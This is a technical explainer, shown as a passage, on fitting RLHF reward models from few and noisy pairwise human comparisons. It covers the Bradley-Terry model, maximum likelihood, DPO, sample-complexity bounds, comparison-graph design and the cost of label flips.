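# Learning a reward model from few and noisy human comparisons

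## Learning a reward function from pairwise choices

A reward model is a function fitted to score an AI system's outputs so that the scores predict which outputs people would choose. Developers use reward models for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as summarising a text well, answering a question helpfully or making a simulated robot do a backflip. They ask people to pick the better output from each of many pairs, fit the reward model to these choices, and then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

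In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This requires a very large number of scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a reward model to score two million training outputs for each task. For the simpler tasks, they trained that reward model on only 5,000 human choices. Having people score all two million outputs would have been impractical, so the reward model did it instead.

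### Why people compare instead of scoring

An alternative to comparisons is to ask people for a score, such as a mark out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues tried this in early experiments, but people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently, and tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found the same with short video clips of simulated robots.

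They also found that comparisons can work better even without human inconsistency. In one test they replaced the human with a program that knew the true total reward of every clip. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to those totals did much worse than one fitted to comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari video games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

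Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that telling a good answer from a bad one takes far less skill than writing a good one. This is a large part of the case for collecting choices and not only example answers written by people. However, a comparison is purely relative. Both outputs may be wrong, in which case the label records only which was less wrong. Some interfaces let people mark how strongly they prefer one output, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the response to a plain choice before fitting the reward model.

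### The training pipeline

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shows the standard sequence. Researchers at OpenAI started with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They collected several summaries of each post from this model and other sources, and sent pairs to paid labellers, who picked the better summary. They then fitted a reward model to these choices and used reinforcement learning to train the policy (the system in training, seen as a rule for producing outputs) to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They could then collect comparisons of the new policy's summaries and repeat the process.

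Labellers preferred summaries from a policy trained on the learned reward, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, to the references 43% of the time.

The policy did not maximise the bare score. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise was

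R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the output and r the fitted reward; π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind that people compared, because hard optimisation can raise the fitted reward while the true reward falls (overoptimisation).

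A reward model can also improve outputs without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n outputs (say, sixteen) for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, the fitting procedure needs an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write Δ for the reward gap, the reward of the first output minus the reward of the second. The model then assumes that a person chooses the first output with probability

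σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

When two options have equal reward, each has a 0.50 probability of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability of choosing the higher-reward option to 0.73, and a gap of 2 raises it to 0.88. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

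The assumption puts all outputs for a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors.

The idea dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that the same person, shown the same pair twice, does not always give the same answer. He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two items are on a scale. For example, the proportion of times people prefer one handwriting specimen to another shows how much they differ in excellence. Thurstone's version uses the bell curve where Bradley-Terry uses σ, and the fitted results are usually very similar, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.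 The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the σ version for chess tournaments at about the same time, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Bradley came to the subject from taste testing. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) retells an example from the 1952 paper about roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Two judges compared each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. When Bradley and Terry pooled the judges' choices, their test found no notable difference between the diets because the judges' preferences had largely cancelled out. Fitting one reward model to many people's choices can hide disagreements in the same way.

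Christiano and colleagues applied the model to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues used the method on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 with larger models and more careful labelling. The method is now a routine stage in training chatbots.

### Fitting the reward to the choices

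Suppose the data hold n comparisons. In comparison i the prompt is x_i, the chosen output is y_i⁺ and the rejected one is y_i⁻. If the choices are independent of one another, the logarithm of the probability that a reward function r gives to the whole record is

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ( r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻) ), summed over i = 1, …, n.

This is the log-likelihood, and the reward function that maximizes it is the maximum likelihood estimate. If r scores the chosen output 2 units above the other, the comparison contributes log 0.88, or −0.13. If r scores it 2 units below, the comparison contributes log 0.12, or −2.13. One comparison that r gets wrong by 2 units therefore lowers the log-likelihood about as much as 17 that it gets right by 2 units, which is one reason wrong labels can do so much damage.

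The simplest reward function is linear. Describe each output by a list of features φ(x, y), give each feature a weight, and let the reward be the weighted sum θ·φ(x, y). The reward gap between two outputs is then

Δ = θ·[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)],

and only the difference between the two feature lists matters. Take an invented case in which the features of a summary are the number of main points it covers and the number of false statements in it, with weights 1 and −2. Summary A covers three points and has one false statement; summary B covers two points and has none. The difference in features is (1, 1), the gap is 1 − 2 = −1, and the model predicts that people will choose A 27% of the time.

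Estimating the weights from recorded choices is ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, with the feature differences as inputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) base much of their statistical account of the field in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on this equivalence, because it lets them apply existing theory about how accurate such estimates are.

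The likelihood depends only on gaps between rewards, so it doesn't determine the zero point of the scale. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves each gap unchanged, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare outputs for the same prompt. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. Developers fix the zero by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. The unit of the scale, however, can be estimated from the data, because doubling every reward changes the predicted probabilities, for example from 0.73 to 0.88.

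In practice, the features come from a language model rather than a handwritten list. The model converts a text into a long list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta), which its last layer uses to predict the next word or word fragment. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a single weighted sum that returns one score, then train the whole network on the comparisons. This is the same linear model as before, except that training changes the features as well as the weights.

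### Direct preference optimisation

It is possible to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the best-known way of doing so in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO. The method starts from the penalised objective R above, for which mathematics supplies the best possible policy exactly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

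r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The difference in reward then depends only on the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under its starting point. Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood gives a formula that trains the policy directly on the recorded choices, without reinforcement learning.

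Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO matches or outperforms the standard pipeline with almost no tuning. It is also much simpler to run. But as Liu and colleagues stress, DPO is still maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward defined implicitly by the policy, so having too few comparisons or errors in them affects it too.

### Few labels and noisy labels

Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so datasets are small by the standards of machine learning.

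| Work | Task | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Atari games | 5,500 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuing a text in a given style | 5,000, each a choice among four |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | 60,000, each a choice among four |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | 64,832 |

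A contractor needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of robot or Atari clips. Comparing text takes longer, and labelling the 2020 summaries took thousands of hours. For current commercial models, prices are easier to find than the number of comparisons. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. He expects teams to discard a good part of the early batches because of poor quality. Companies publish little about how they collect their data, and as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Many teams avoid the expense by having another AI model make the comparisons.

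Whether a dataset is small depends on what it has to cover. In the style task of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy wrote 24 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 continuations. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the roughly 20,000 that people saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

The labels are also noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of choices go to the worse output when the gap is 1. People also misread, get tired, misunderstand their instructions, or want different things, like the two judges of roast pork. Thurstone could deal with inconsistency by having an observer judge each pair many times and working with the proportions. Modern datasets rarely allow this. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their questions to more than one labeller, so most questions had a single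 answer. The noise can then average out only across different outputs, to the extent that the reward model treats them as alike.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that get mixed together here. A new waiter who knows nothing of a regular guest's habits has epistemic uncertainty about whether the guest will order tea or coffee, and watching the guest for longer reduces it. After two hundred mornings, the waiter knows that the guest orders tea seven times in ten, but still cannot say what the guest will order tomorrow. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the choice itself, so further watching does not reduce it.

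In a reward model, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the size of the gap Δ, and aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in choices that remains once Δ is known. The guest's habit corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 in favour of tea. A single prediction does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. A reward model may return a probability of 0.50 because people are evenly split between two outputs, or because its training data contained nothing similar to either of them. More labels would help only in the second case.

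## How much a comparison reveals and how many are needed

Suppose that people all want the same thing, never misread a text, and choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Inferring the reward is still hard, because each label is only a partly random answer to one yes-or-no question.

### The information in one label

To measure what a label teaches about the gap Δ, let y be 1 if the person chooses the first output and 0 otherwise, and let p = σ(Δ). The log-likelihood of this single label is

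ℓ(Δ) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so differentiating gives

dℓ/dΔ = y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p = y − p.

This slope is the pull of the label on the estimate. If the model gives the first output a 95% chance and the person chooses it, the pull is only 0.05. If the person chooses the other output, the pull is −0.95. At the true gap the pulls average zero, and their variance is the Fisher information of the label:

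E[(y − p)²] = p(1 − p).

The information in independent labels adds up, so after n labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap (the typical size of its error) is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

| Gap Δ | Better output wins | Fisher information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 64 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 81 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 152 |
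| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 354 |

A label gives the most information about the size of the gap between two outputs when they are equally good. At a gap of 3 it gives less than a fifth as much, and each further unit divides the information by nearly e. Large gaps are hard to tell apart because they differ only in how often the worse output wins, which is rare in all of them. Three changed choices in a hundred move the estimated gap by 0.12 if they raise an output's wins from 50 to 53, but by 0.95 if they raise its wins from 95 to 98.

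### How many labels settle one pair

Finding out which output is better is a different problem from measuring by how much, and here a wide gap helps. Suppose the better output wins each comparison with probability q, and n people vote. It gets nq votes on average, with a variance of nq(1 − q). The majority is right about 95% of the time when this average lies 1.645 standard deviations above n/2, which gives

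n ≈ 2.7 · q(1 − q) / (q − ½)².

| Better output wins | Gap Δ | Labels for a 95% chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | about 270 |
| 60% | 0.4 | about 65 |
| 73% | 1 | about 10 |

For small gaps, q − ½ is close to Δ/4, and the formula reduces to roughly 11/Δ². Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed. At a win rate of 60%, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected would be enough for about 1,000 pairs, and the majority vote would still be wrong on about 50 of them.

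In practice the reward model has to combine evidence from many different pairs, and most of the theory is about how well it can do this.

### When the estimate is infinite

Small samples can also leave the fit without a finite solution. If output A beats output B in k of n comparisons, the log-likelihood is highest where the predicted win rate equals k/n, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap Δ is log[k/(n − k)]. Two wins out of three give an estimate of log 2, or 0.69. With three wins out of three, the log-likelihood is 3 log σ(Δ), which is −0.38 at a gap of 2, −0.02 at a gap of 5 and −0.0001 at a gap of 10. It keeps rising towards zero as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximises it.

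Unanimous labels are common. With a true gap of 1, three labels all agree 41% of the time (0.73³ + 0.27³), five labels 21% of the time, and ten labels 4% of the time. With a true gap of 3, even ten labels all agree 62% of the time. Most pairs in modern datasets have only one label, which is unanimous by default.

L. R. Ford found the general condition for a finite estimate in 1957. It uses a graph with an arrow from one item to another if anyone has preferred the first to the second. As *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the theorem, a finite estimate exists, and is unique once the zero of the scale is fixed, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. Fang and colleagues give an equivalent test: however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other.

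If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the estimate is finite and all three rewards are equal. If A beat C instead, A never lost, and its fitted reward grows without limit. The estimate is therefore finite only when every possible ranking of the items conflicts with at least one choice. Perfectly consistent choices reveal the order of the items but put no upper limit on the gaps between their rewards.

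*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes explicit that a finite maximum likelihood estimate depends on the results of the comparisons, as well as on whether the comparisons link all the items together. This means that its existence can't be confirmed until the labels are in. When there is no finite estimate, some of the fitted win probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan describe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large rewards, restores a finite estimate.

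### Comparing many items

Pooling is simplest when the same items appear in several comparisons, as players do in a tournament. Statisticians represent the comparisons as a comparison graph, with a dot for each of the N items and a line between any two that people have compared. If people have compared both A and B with C but not with each other, the model can still estimate the gap between A and B by adding the gap from A to C and the gap from C to B.

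The errors add up along the route as well, so the shape of the graph matters. A matrix called the graph Laplacian captures this. For comparison i, let x_i be a list of N numbers with +1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. The Laplacian is

Λ = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ, summed over i = 1, …, n.

If v lists the error in each item's estimated reward, then vᵀΛv is the average of (v_a − v_b)² over the recorded comparisons, where a and b are the two items compared. This is the average squared error in the reward gaps that people were asked about. The Fisher information about all N rewards together is n times Λ, with each comparison weighted by its own p(1 − p).

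The smallest eigenvalue of Λ is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the gaps between them. The second smallest, κ, measures how well connected the graph is. It is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and close to zero if the graph has a bottleneck.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) derived minimax bounds for this problem. The minimax error is the error of the best possible method on the worst possible set of true rewards, so it marks a limit that no cleverness in the fitting can beat. Apart from constants, they found:

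- The average squared error in the compared gaps is of order N/n for every connected graph.
- The total squared error in the N rewards is at least of order N²/n whatever the graph, and maximum likelihood keeps it within order N/(κn).

| Comparison graph | κ | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: every pair is compared | 2/(N − 1) | order N²/n |
| Star: every item is compared with one central item | 1/(N − 1) | order N²/n |
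| Chain: each item is compared with the next | about 10/N³ | between order N³/n and N⁴/n |

Suppose that 101 items have nearly equal rewards and there is money for 10,000 comparisons. In a chain, each of the 100 links gets 100 labels, so the estimated gap between two neighbours has a standard error of 0.2. The estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of 100 such estimates, so its standard error is 2. In a star, each link also gets 100 labels, but any two outer items are only two links apart, so the standard error of their gap is 0.28. In a complete graph, each of the 5,050 pairs gets only about two labels, but every pair is also linked through each of the other 99 items, which brings the standard error down to 0.2 for every pair.

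Simulations by Shah and colleagues agreed with the theory. Errors were lowest for the complete graph and the star, and among the highest for the chain and the "barbell", which is two thoroughly compared groups connected by a single pair. Barbell-like data arise easily. For example, most comparisons of films are within a genre.

The constants in these bounds depend on how large the rewards may be. If the rewards are unbounded, the minimax error is infinite, because no finite sample can precisely determine a probability very close to 0 or 1. This is also why three wins out of three give an infinite gap. Shah and colleagues found that asking for numerical scores instead of comparisons would not change how the error depends on N and n. Any advantage of scores is a constant factor that depends on how noisy they are.

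All of this depends on the Bradley-Terry formula. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 84% of the time, so A and C need not be compared directly. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, studied weaker assumptions, such as a fixed ranking in which the better item always wins with the same probability. In that case, even unlimited labels on a connected graph may not reveal the remaining win rates. The star, one of the best designs under Bradley-Terry, is then among the worst, because if two outer items both beat the centre, the results don't show which of them is better.

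### Ranking several outputs at once

A labeller who has already read the prompt can rank several outputs with little extra effort. The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. It assumes that the labeller picks the best of K outputs, choosing each with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way until all are ranked. OpenAI's researchers collected rankings for InstructGPT, but they split each one into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted Bradley-Terry to the pairs as if they were separate comparisons.

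Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, while four outputs can be ranked in only 24. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that an estimate fitted to the separate pairs still approaches the true reward as the data grow. But fitting the whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently in the long run. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking estimate had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine outputs per ranking than with four.

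Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples suggests the opposite, because it contains an extra factor of K⁴ for the whole-ranking method. They attribute this factor to a loose proof. Shah and colleagues analysed a simpler task, in which people only pick the best of several items. In this task, offering more options changes the error by a constant factor but not its dependence on N and n. Psychologists advise against offering more than about seven options, which limits how much this can reduce the error.

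### Sharing evidence through features

In text datasets, people compare only responses to the same prompt, so no comparison connects responses to different prompts. HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preferences between chatbot replies, contains 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 replies, according to Fang and colleagues, so each reply appears in only one comparison. If each reply had its own independent reward, every estimated gap within a pair would be infinite and every gap between pairs would be unknown.

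A reward model avoids this because it is a single function of the text, so training on one pair changes its scores for all others. In the linear version, the reward is θ·φ(x, y), with d features and d weights. The number of comparisons needed then depends on d, and no longer directly on the number of items.

The best-known answer is Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

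‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ].

The symbols mean the following.

- θ* is the true list of weights, d the number of features and n the number of comparisons.
- Σ is the average of z_i z_iᵀ over the comparisons, where z_i is the difference between the two feature lists in comparison i.
- ‖v‖_(Σ+λI) stands for √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)v), where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0, its square is the average squared error in the predicted gaps of the compared pairs.
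- λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. It makes errors count a little even in directions that the data never explored.
- δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and C is a fixed constant.
- B is the greatest length that θ* may have, and L the greatest length of any feature list, so that all rewards lie between −LB and LB.
- γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

Apart from γ, the bound has a familiar form, with the average squared error shrinking in proportion to d/n, so twice as many features need twice as many comparisons. Choosing λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) makes the two terms under the root equal, so the second increases the bound by only a factor of √2. If the compared pairs vary in every direction, λ can be zero and the second term disappears. If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, then Σ is the graph Laplacian and d is the number of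 items, which is the problem Shah and colleagues had studied.

The factor γ is p(1 − p) for a reward gap of LB, which is the Fisher information of a label on a very uneven pair. (Two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB, and a later theorem in the same paper uses 2LB in γ.) The number of comparisons the bound requires grows with 1/γ², which is 26 when LB is 1, 91 when it is 2, 490 when it is 3 and about 22,600 when it is 5. Each further unit of LB multiplies the requirement by a factor that approaches e², or about 7.4.

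This worst-case factor can be very pessimistic. The proof treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the most uneven pair possible, whereas most real pairs may be fairly close. With 4,096 features, rewards between −2 and 2, and a target typical error of 0.5 in the compared gaps, the lemma would require about 1.5 million comparisons if C were 1. The classical large-sample approximation, in which the average squared error is d divided by n · p(1 − p), gives about 83,000 if the typical gap is 1. Both figures exceed the size of the early datasets, but the first is about 18 times the second.

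Some newer methods avoid the exponential factor by collecting more comparisons while the policy is training. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) takes this approach, where R_max is the largest possible reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of such work that judges a policy by how its outputs fare in comparisons rather than by how much reward they lose. This suits the problem because comparisons measure large rewards poorly. These methods don't help with a dataset that is already complete.

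A second limitation is that the lemma bounds the error averaged over the pairs that people compared, which implies little about pairs of a different kind. In the invented example, summaries have two features, the number of main points covered and the number of false statements. If the two summaries in every recorded pair had the same number of false statements, the second entry of every z_i would be zero, and the labels would carry no information about the weight on false statements. The fitted reward could give false statements zero or even positive weight, and the bound would still hold. A policy that simply maximises the fitted reward can therefore perform very badly however many comparisons there are.

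### More features than comparisons

The lemma is of little use when n is smaller than d. Since γ is never more than 0.25, the bound on the typical error is already at least 4C when n equals d, and a reward gap of 4 raises the win rate from 50% to 98%.

Suppose there are 4,096 features and 700 comparisons, the number that Christiano and colleagues collected for one robot task. Each comparison gives one equation, θ·z_i = 1, which requires the chosen output to score one unit higher than the rejected one. With 700 equations and 4,096 unknowns, a solution exists as long as no z_i is a linear combination of the others, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Doubling θ then doubles every gap and raises the likelihood, and this can be repeated without limit. Statisticians call such data separable, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is again infinite.

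A finite maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist even when there are more comparisons than features. Candès and Sur (2018) proved in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that large logistic regressions with normally distributed features have a sharp threshold in the number of features per observation. Above it, the probability that a finite estimate exists goes to zero. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) gives a formula for the threshold, which is one half if the labels are purely random. With 4,096 features, a finite estimate therefore requires at least 8,192 comparisons.

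If the labels do reflect the features, it takes more comparisons to rule out a perfect fit. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) explains that a stronger signal makes the labels agree with the true weights more often, which makes it more likely that some set of weights fits every label. Clear preferences can therefore make the fitted probabilities worse. A reward model fitted to such separable data will be far too confident, though it may still rank outputs well, because the data can indicate the right direction for the weights without determining their size.

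The number of distinct outputs matters as well as the number of labels. N outputs have at most N − 1 linearly independent differences, so no amount of relabelling the same 500 outputs can determine 4,096 weights. In *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) studied random pairs drawn from a fixed pool of N outputs. They showed that a pool of order d/ε² outputs and about dN(log N)³/ε² comparisons are enough to estimate d weights to within an error of ε, up to overall scale. Their proof requires that many comparisons, but the task may need far fewer.

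For language models, a dimension of 4,096 probably overstates the difficulty. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually lie close to a surface of far lower dimension. If a few dozen directions account for nearly all the variation between outputs, a few thousand comparisons can reveal a good deal about the reward along those directions. The other directions matter only if the policy later produces outputs that vary along them.

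### What changes with neural networks

The linear theory assumes that the features are fixed in advance. Zhu and colleagues leave open how their bound would apply to a network whose features change during training.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop the linear form. They assume only that the true reward is a smooth function of its inputs, and they fit a deep network by maximum likelihood. Leaving out logarithms and several constants, the average squared error of the fitted reward is at most of order

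n^(−s/(d + 2s)) / (γκ).

Here d is the number of inputs, and s is the smoothness of the true reward (roughly, how many times it can be differentiated). The other two quantities, γ and κ, carry over from the simpler theories. γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) within the assumed range of rewards, so the exponential penalty for a wide range remains. κ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph, which connects the possible outputs.

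With a more flexible model, the error falls more slowly as comparisons are added. In the linear theory, halving the squared error takes twice as many comparisons. With ten inputs and s = 2, the exponent here is −1/7, so halving the error takes 2⁷, or 128, times as many.

Luo and colleagues use a bound on the error in the reward to bound the regret, which is the reward lost by picking the output with the highest fitted score instead of the truly best one. In general, their bound on the regret is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. It improves if the best output usually beats its rivals by a clear margin, and in the limit of very clear margins it is proportional to the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.01, the bound is 0.22 in the general case and 0.01 in the limit, before constants. Wide gaps in reward are hard to measure, but a rough measurement is enough to pick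 the best output when it is far ahead.

They also ran simulations with ten inputs and 16,384 training comparisons, using networks of 64 to about 20 million parameters. Regret fell as the networks grew, stayed low over a broad range of sizes, and rose again for the largest. In a second test, they made some of the training pairs nearly even, with win rates between 40% and 60%, and left the test data unchanged. Regret rose steadily as the share of nearly even pairs increased.

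A later paper, *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives a better rate. It combines a separate score for each item with a neural network for the circumstances of each comparison, and tests the model on tennis results. The network's squared error shrinks as n^(−2s/(d + 2s)), so in the example with ten inputs, halving the error takes 11 times as many comparisons instead of 128. This rate matches the known minimax limit, so no method can improve on it without assuming more about the reward. With a hundred inputs, halving the error would still take about 67 million times as many comparisons.

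None of these figures describes a real reward model well. The 2025 bound assumes a fixed list of N possible outputs, all connected in one comparison graph, and κ can be no larger than 2/(N − 1), so the bound guarantees nothing for the 10^113 continuations in the style task of Ziegler and colleagues. Both analyses also treat the network as if it were trained from scratch, whereas developers start from a pretrained language model. A minimax rate describes the hardest reward to learn at a given smoothness, but the real one may depend on only a few qualities.

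Practice suggests that a model can often learn from far fewer comparisons than its number of parameters, or even features, would imply. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a medical study that trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among just 80 images. On test data, the network scored 0.92 on a measure of accuracy called the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

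## Noise in human choices: kinds, measured rates and cost

The sample sizes in the previous section hold only if people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but real labels depart from it in several ways. Researchers call all of these departures noise, and often use the same word for the randomness the model already includes.

### Four things called noise

Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices are random even when nobody makes a mistake. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels simulated from this model favored the option with the lower true reward. The fitting procedure already allows for such labels.

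Random flips are label reversals unrelated to the content of the outputs, such as those caused by a slip of the finger. The flip rate ε is the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the choice given by the model. Guessing also causes random flips. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Half of the tosses match the careful answer, so the flip rate is (1 − η)/2. An annotator who guesses on 40% of the pairs has a flip rate of 20%.

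Other errors depend on the pair. People make more mistakes when the two outputs are nearly alike, are long, or differ in a detail that is easy to miss. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) models this by replacing the constant flip rate ε with a function of the two outputs, so the rate can be close to zero for some pairs and above 50% for others. In one of its examples, a person judging clips of a simulated robot playing football overlooks the ball because it is so hard to see.

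Finally, a person may have no settled preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question twice, months apart, gave close to random answers. Such answers are usually called non-attitudes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this term to human feedback on AI. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference carries some information about what a person cares about, but different wording may reverse it.

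Collecting more labels averages out Bradley-Terry randomness and random flips, but it does not help on pairs where most labels are wrong or where there is no preference to find.

### What random flips cost

Let p = σ(Δ) be the probability that a careful person chooses the first output. A recorded label favours the first output if the person chose it and no flip occurred, or if the person chose the second and a flip did occur. The observed win rate is therefore

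q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½),

so flips pull every win rate towards 50%. With a flip rate of 20%, a win rate of 73% becomes 64%. As long as ε is below one half, the better output still wins more often than it loses, and enough labels will reveal which one it is.

The Fisher information that a yes-or-no label with probability q gives about Δ is (dq/dΔ)² / [q(1 − q)]. Since dq/dΔ = (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), this equals

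(1 − 2ε)² · [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)].

Without flips, q equals p and the expression reduces to the p(1 − p) of the previous section. At a tie, p and q both equal 1/2 and the information is (1 − 2ε)²/4. Reaching the same standard error as without flips then takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

| Flip rate | More labels needed at a tie | At a gap of 1 | At a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 4 times |
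| 20% | 2.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 7.7 times | 30 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 32 times | 134 times |

Flips do more harm when the gap is wide, because the worse output rarely wins without them. At a gap of 3, a flip rate of 20% raises the worse output's share of wins from 5% to 23%, so most of its wins are flips. The same factors apply to the simpler task of finding the better output by majority vote. At a gap of 1, a 95% chance of the right answer takes about 10 labels without flips and about 32 with a flip rate of 20%.

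These figures assume that the analyst knows ε. If the fitting procedure ignores flips, it also underestimates the gaps, and more labels do not correct this. With a flip rate of 20% and unlimited labels on a pair, such a procedure estimates a true gap of 3 as 1.22 and a true gap of 1 as 0.57.

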